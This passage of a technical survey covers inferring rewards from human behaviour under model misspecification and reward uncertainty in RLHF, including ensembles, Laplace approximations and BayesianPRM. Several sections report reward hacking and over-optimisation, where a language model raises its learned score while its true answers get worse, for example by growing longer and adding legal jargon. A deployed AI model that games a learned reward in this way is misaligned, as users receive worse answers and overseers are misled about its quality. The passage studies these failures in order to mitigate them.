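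A wider set of hypotheses can prevent false certainty, but it may not reveal the truth. In the junction example, suppose the agent allows for a habit of always going left or always going right. A habit of going right on 29 per cent of days explains the data perfectly if θ is true, and so does a habit of going left on 17 per cent of days if θ′ is true. With a flat prior over the strength of the habit, the agent ends up giving θ and θ′ nearly equal probability. This uncertainty is useful because it gives the agent a reason to look for other evidence, such as how the person behaves when roadworks disrupt the routine.

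### Estimating how reliable the person is

Inferring β alone is easier. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people acting on four reward functions that the robot already knew, chose the β that best explained their behaviour, and used it to infer unknown rewards. When the simulated behaviour was very noisy, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true β.

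The method also helped with people who were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moments. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic about their chances, because no value of β describes them well. In a study with seven real people, it improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

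Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the three-state example, suppose θ₃ is true but the person walks to A by accident. This slip multiplies the odds of θ₁ against θ₃ by about 1,800 at β = 0.5, but by only about 4 at β = 0.1. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a value that is too low if in doubt, and Bajgar and colleagues reached the same conclusion when testing QVIRL. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β does no harm still holds for an observer who knows the whole policy, but an observer who has seen only a few choices can mistake an accident for strong evidence.

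At the junction, inferring β keeps the agent usefully uncertain to some extent. As β approaches zero, both hypotheses predict 50 per cent left turns, so the agent concludes that the turns are weak evidence about the reward. With a flat prior on β, the odds against θ settle at about 2 to 1 instead of growing without limit. But if the habit lowered the share of left turns to 45 per cent, the agent would still converge on θ′, though about 26 times more slowly.

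### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A posterior compares hypotheses only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them is good. An agent can check this by calculating how probable the evidence is under its best hypothesis. Freedman and colleagues argue that if a person chooses something the robot thought impossible, the robot should fall back on a safe default policy. In the Boltzmann model, though, every available option has some probability, so the agent needs a threshold for how much surprise to tolerate. Freedman and colleagues also recommend assuming a long list of options, which makes seemingly impossible choices even rarer.

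The agent may become confident before it notices a problem. After 100 turns at the junction, with 50 to the left, it gives odds of 800 to 1 in favour of θ′. Under θ′, the chance of 50 or more left turns is about 3 per cent, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If 200 of 400 turns are to the left, the chance of that many or more under θ′ is about 3 in 100,000, and the agent should doubt its model.

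This check can't detect some errors. If the habit made the person go left exactly 40 per cent of the time, θ′ would fit perfectly. When the check does find a problem, the agent still has to decide what to believe instead. Falling back on a broader distribution, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues do, would restore some uncertainty, whereas only flagging the problem would leave the false posterior in place.

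### Tempering the update

Another remedy is to give the evidence less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

p_w(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^w p(θ)

This correction is right if the agent has counted the same information several times. Suppose a person makes a new decision once every four days and repeats it on the other three. One hundred daily observations then contain only 25 decisions, and w = 1/4 gives exactly the same posterior as 25 independent observations.

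Tempering doesn't change which hypothesis fits best. At the junction, setting w = 1/2 reduces the odds against θ after 100 turns from 800:1 to about 28:1, but they reach 800:1 after 200 turns. To stay uncertain, the agent would have to reduce w as the data accumulate. Capping the total evidence at 20 turns' worth would keep the odds near 4:1, but the agent would also learn less when its model was right. Jewson adds that a single value of w generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

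Robust updates replace the log-likelihood with a score that gives extreme observations less influence. This would help with the accidental walk to A. A model that allows for lapses would also help, since a 5 per cent chance of choosing at random lowers the factor of 1,800 to about 52. Neither helps with a steady habit, because the observed 50 per cent is closer to 40 than to 70, both by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and by common robust measures of distance.

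There is also evidence against widening posteriors as a general rule. In *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025), Bayesian agents playing simple video games did better when their posteriors were made narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. The researchers found faults in both the prior and the likelihood, and a better prior improved performance. Those agents could see their own scores, but an agent that infers a person's reward from behaviour has no such way to check whether greater confidence is helping.

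### How false confidence changes the choice of target

Once an agent is certain of one hypothesis, nearly all the rules for choosing a target select the same one. Suppose the three hypotheses in the three-state example are true with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but a wrong model of the person always leaves the agent certain of θ₁. The agent then goes straight to A, for an average reward of 5.6 and a worst case of −10. The table shows the rewards each rule would have produced with the correct posterior, ignoring any reward lost to learning and assuming the person makes no mistakes.

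| Rule | Average reward | Worst case | Average lost through false certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | 5.6 | −10 | 0 |
| Be cautious | 5 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Propose A and let the person block it | 6.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Learn θ first | 10.1 | 5 | 4.5 |

Learning first loses the most value. The same would happen if the agent were certain of θ₂ or θ₃, because all the rules would again choose the same target and learning first started with the highest value. An agent that is certain of θ expects to gain nothing from asking a question. If it keeps observing anyway, it interprets the new evidence with the same wrong model and may become even more confident.

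Exploration doesn't necessarily correct the mistake either. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studies Thompson sampling when the true reward function is not among the hypotheses. The posterior quickly settles on a set of hypotheses that fit comparatively well. With a correct model, the average loss per round would shrink to zero, but here it may not, though it stayed fairly small in simulations. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes how an agent's actions can produce data that sustain its false belief. For example, an agent that is sure option A is best may never collect evidence about option B.

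When the model is wrong, a cautious agent loses protection rather than average reward. The worst-case rule is a partial exception because it ignores probabilities, so it would still choose B as long as θ₃ remained on the list. But an agent that works with samples from its posterior would soon stop drawing θ₃. Deference fails because the agent expects no benefit from asking about a plan it is sure is good. The person can still stop the agent if the off switch works whatever the agent believes, as in Carey's built-in rule.

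## Whether reward uncertainty helps when training language models

Developers train many language models on a reward inferred from people's choices. These models are far larger than the agents in most of the earlier experiments, so exact inference is infeasible. Training also optimizes much harder for the inferred reward, so any errors in it have more effect on what the model learns.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

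In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y), learns to predict these choices. The standard likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

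This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. Burke and colleagues used the same formula to compare ultrasound images. With language models, responses take the place of states, so choosing a target means choosing which response to give.

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), most developers fit a single set of parameters θ by maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices. Like any single estimate, the resulting score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Under a good posterior over θ, scores would have a much larger variance for responses unlike anything in the data.

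Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If τ is the weight on this penalty, which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / τ )

Suppose the original model gives a certain bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 10 and everything else 0. With τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of this response by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the trained model gives it 69 per cent of the time. Gans (2026) shows in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that this exponential reweighting can amplify errors in a learned reward.

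### Over-optimisation

A language model is over-optimised when its score from a learned reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose with the square root of the divergence from the original model and then declined.

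*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a recent example from legal reasoning. Over three early checkpoints, the learned score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. In a larger comparison of the model before and after training, 141 of 320 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

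An imperfect reward model doesn't have to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every response's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct. The damage comes from errors that favour some responses over others, because optimisation selects for responses whose scores are too high.

### Approximating the posterior

The most common approximation is an ensemble. Researchers train several reward models with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data, and treat each as a draw from the posterior. The mean of the scores estimates the reward, and the standard deviation estimates the uncertainty. To save computing power, the reward models can share one frozen language model and differ only in a small output network or in LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to the frozen model.

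Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, so two ensemble members can differ by a constant, which would look like uncertainty. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* therefore include a penalty that centres the scores on zero. A second penalty keeps each member close to its random starting point so that the members stay different.

A Laplace approximation starts from one fitted model. It puts a Gaussian around the fitted parameters and makes it narrow in the directions where a small change would make the recorded choices much less probable. For a linear output layer r = θᵀz, where z is the frozen network's description of the prompt and response, the covariance is the inverse of

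H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ describe the preferred and rejected responses, p is the fitted probability of the recorded choice, and 1/λ is the prior variance of each weight. The variance of a response's reward is zᵀH⁻¹z, which has the same form as φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s) in the linear case.

In an invented example, z measures politeness and length, and λ = 1. People have compared 40 pairs of responses that differed by 1 in politeness and had the same length, and in each pair they were about equally likely to choose either response. The politeness weight then has a variance of 1/(40 × 0.25 + 1) = 0.09, while the length weight keeps its prior variance of 1. The reward for a response with a length of 3 has a standard deviation of about 3, so a cautious rule would penalise that response.

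The same approach works for LoRA adapters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains how to treat the network's output as linear in the adapter's parameters near their fitted values, which turns a Gaussian over parameters into a Gaussian over outputs. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses the resulting variance to penalise uncertain scores. However, a Laplace approximation describes only the region around one solution. It also can't detect errors in the frozen part of the network. If z is nearly the same for a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, both get nearly the same score and variance.

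Variational methods fit a convenient distribution directly. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) treats alignment as Bayesian IRL. The text so far is the state, the next token (a word or part of one) is the action, and the language model supplies the Q-values for a Boltzmann policy. A second network outputs a distribution over rewards. One version learns from demonstrations and another from comparisons. The method builds on AVRIL and may share its overconfidence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also uses a variational method. It infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples of a user's preferences, so the reward can change with each user.

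*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble, a dropout method and the linear Laplace approximation on three sets of preference comparisons. The Laplace method did best in most settings. The network's size and initialization mattered most. Methods that relied on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained to predict preferences. The paper measured only the accuracy and calibration of the reward models, so it doesn't show which method would produce the best language model.

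### What ensembles achieved

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles against a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They flipped 25 per cent of its choices to imitate disagreement between people, then trained groups of five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus half the variance.

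Their simplest test was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. With noisy labels and n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent over the average single reward model. The two cautious rules avoided the over-optimisation that eventually occurred with the mean.

They also trained the language model with PPO. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final model considerably worse.

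The decline under the mean rule suggests that the ensemble approximated the posterior poorly. A correct posterior mean would not overestimate the quality of the chosen response on average, even after a search through 12,500 responses, because searching by that score adds no evidence about θ. One likely reason for the poor approximation is that neural networks can extrapolate to extreme scores for unfamiliar responses, while a correct posterior would pull those scores towards the prior.

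Caution raised the average reward here because it partly corrected a bad posterior, as it had for AVRIL. It can't raise the average reward when the posterior is correct.

### Errors that every member shares

Caution based on disagreement between reward models works only if the models disagree. Suppose five reward models score the bad response from the earlier example, and only one overrates it, by 10 points. The mean score is 2 and the minimum is 0, so the trained model still gives the response less than 0.1 per cent of the time under either rule. If that one model overrates it by 50 points, the mean rises to 10 and a model trained on the mean again gives mostly the bad response, while the minimum stays at 0. If all five overrate it by 10 points, the mean and the minimum are both 10, the variance is zero, and no rule helps.

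Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models generalised better when their members had different random seeds from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, but several kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error of each member into a shared part c and an individual part u. With J members, the variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement are

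Var(c) + Var(u)/J and (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

The second expression omits the shared part. If both parts have a variance of 1, averaging five members reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more members can never reduce it below 1. In one of their tests, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and mistakes in those scores look like errors that all the evaluators share.

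They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Adding any function h of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the scores fit both descriptions equally well. This is the identifiability problem again, with shared errors in place of potential shaping. Telling the two descriptions apart requires outside evidence, such as a check of whether an answer is correct.

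*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward approaches the policy for the true reward. If the models share a bias, the trained policy instead approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

Afrin and Shihab tested different rules on school-level maths problems, so they could check correctness exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and up to five evaluators scored the answers. The model answered 44 of the problems correctly at least once.

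| Rule | Problems where the chosen answer was correct |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

Averaging and caution differed by only one problem, which is well within chance, and every rule missed most of the correct answers. Caution may have mattered more for Coste and colleagues because they searched through far more responses, which gives individual errors more chances to determine which response is chosen.

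### Caution and optimism in one formula

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the main rules are versions of one formula. The cautious score of a response is

−τ log E[ exp(−r/τ) ]

where the average runs over the posterior. It equals the lowest expected reward that an adversary could produce by changing the posterior, when the adversary pays a price of τ for each unit of divergence. As τ grows, the score approaches the mean. As τ shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. If the posterior is Gaussian, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, so Coste and colleagues' penalty of half the variance corresponds to τ = 1.

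Reversing both minus signs gives the optimistic score that K-learning uses to explore. The table applies both versions to the three-state example.

| Score | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, τ = 1 | −7.7 | 5 | 0.4 | B |
| Cautious, τ = 10 | 3.0 | 5 | 2.4 | B |
| Mean | 5.6 | 5 | 3.6 | A |
| Optimistic, τ = 10 | 7.1 | 5 | 5.3 | A |
| Optimistic, τ = 1 | 9.5 | 5 | 10.8 | C |

The cautious score selects A only when τ is above about 36. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same τ as in the penalty on the language model, which would leave no extra setting to tune. But they acknowledge that the two values have different purposes and need not be equal. A designer may want the language model to stay close to the original for reasons unrelated to the quality of the posterior. Their paper contains no experiments.

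The formula also doesn't determine whether to use caution or optimism, because each version follows from a different assumption about what the score is for. Caution has some theoretical support when no more data will arrive. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right kinds of responses. A third option is to give uncertain scores less weight in training without lowering them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this and reports less reward hacking on three datasets.

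### BayesianPRM

BayesianPRM, the method in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, applies a cautious average to the individual steps of a solution. The reward of a partial solution is the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from it. Researchers estimate this probability for the training data by letting a model continue each partial solution 16 times and counting the successes.

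These estimates can be misleading for two reasons. The reward model may generalise badly to new problems, and the model that produced the training labels may be better at finishing solutions than the one in use, which makes the scores too high on average. BayesianPRM uses 20 small reward networks on top of one shared language model, and addresses each source of error with a separate adjustment to the networks' weights.

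The first adjustment favours reliable members. If K of N continuations succeeded and member m predicted a success rate of rₘ, the ideal weight is proportional to

( rₘᴷ (1 − rₘ)ᴺ⁻ᴷ )^(1/β₁)

With β₁ = 1 this is Bayes' rule with a flat prior. The researchers use β₁ = 0.05, which raises the likelihood to the 20th power, the opposite of tempering. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, Bayes' rule gives a prediction of 0.75 about twice the weight of a prediction of 0.6, while β₁ = 0.05 gives it about 8 million times the weight. The weights are less extreme in practice because new problems come without a count of successes, so a separate network has to predict the weights from the partial solution. The researchers train this network on 20 per cent of the data, which they don't use to train the reward networks.

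The second adjustment multiplies each weight by exp(−rₘ/β₂), with β₂ also set to 0.05. If two equally weighted members predict 0.9 and 0.8, their weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the score falls from 0.85 to 0.81. The final score is the weighted average of all 20 predictions.

In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem in four visual reasoning benchmarks, most of them mathematical. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

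| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 51.79 |
| Most common answer | 54.32 |
| Single reward model | 54.96 |
| Plain average of the ensemble | 55.35 |
| BayesianPRM without the reliability adjustment | 55.87 |
| BayesianPRM without the cautious adjustment | 55.74 |
| BayesianPRM | 56.50 |

Adding caution to the reliability-weighted average raised scores by about 0.8 points. This gain is small, given that results on individual benchmarks varied by roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points between training runs, but it appeared on all four benchmarks. When a different language model wrote the solutions, BayesianPRM scored 53.05 per cent, compared with 52.24 per cent for a single reward model.

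The scores themselves improved more clearly. The average squared error fell from 0.209 with a single reward model to 0.173, and the part due to overestimates fell from 0.195 to 0.148. BayesianPRM also scored higher at finding mistakes on a separate benchmark of human-labelled steps, with 62.2 overall against 59.8.

Diversity among the networks mattered as much as the adjustments. Each of the 20 networks has a fixed random component that makes it differ from the rest. Reducing the weight of this component from 10 to 0.1 lowered accuracy to 55.19 per cent, slightly below the plain average. But all 20 networks take the same internal description of the problem as input, so any mistake in that description affects all of them.

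The cautious adjustment corrects for a known tendency to overestimate, so it would do harm if the scores were too low. The researchers note that the best β₂ depends on the dataset and has to be set by hand. On one benchmark, a weaker adjustment (β₂ = 0.1) worked better. These tests also put little pressure on the reward model. By the formula Coste and colleagues use, picking the best of 16 moves the output about 1.8 units of divergence from the original model, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether BayesianPRM would prevent over-optimisation if developers trained a language model on its scores.

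### Thompson sampling with human comparisons

A learner can explore when people keep providing comparisons during training. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) studies a learner that keeps a posterior over value functions. In each round, the learner produces two courses of behaviour, one from a newly sampled value function and the other from an older policy. A person picks the better one, and the learner updates its posterior using a likelihood similar to the Bradley–Terry model.

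They prove that total regret after T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, multiplied by factors that depend on the length of the task and the complexity of the value functions. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and with 100 times as many rounds, the bound on it is 10 times smaller.

The guarantee requires the learner to know how differences in reward affect a person's choices. The true value function must be among the learner's hypotheses, and updating any hypothesis with the equation that links rewards and values must give another hypothesis in the set. The main analysis also assumes known transition probabilities, although Feng and Fu argue that estimating them would not change the leading term. These probabilities are easy to know for a language model, because adding a token has a predictable result. The assumptions about the person are much harder to meet,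 and Dai's work on misspecified models suggests that Thompson sampling can settle on a false reward if they fail.

The bound also depends on a constant κ, which is large when some choices are almost certain. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but their definition implies a value of at least exp(H) + 2 + exp(−H) for a task with H steps worth up to 1 point each, or about 22,000 for ten steps. Under this model, people would pick the better course 99.97 per cent of the time if it were 8 points ahead and 99.995 per cent if it were 10 points ahead, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell the two leads apart.

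Feng and Fu's result is theoretical, and the practical evidence for exploration is mixed. *RewardUQ* cites several studies that used reward uncertainty to learn more from each human comparison. But Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. This was because the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

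None of these studies compares averaging, caution and exploration on the same language model with real people as judges, but together they suggest that the best of the three depends on the stage of training. While people are still comparing responses, showing them one with an uncertain reward carries little risk, and their judgements may correct the reward model. Once the comparisons stop and heavy optimisation begins, nobody will correct the model when it overrates a response, and Coste and colleagues' results favour caution. Averaging is a reasonable default when the search is small, as in Afrin and Shihab's test, where the quality of the evaluators mattered far more than the rule for combining them.
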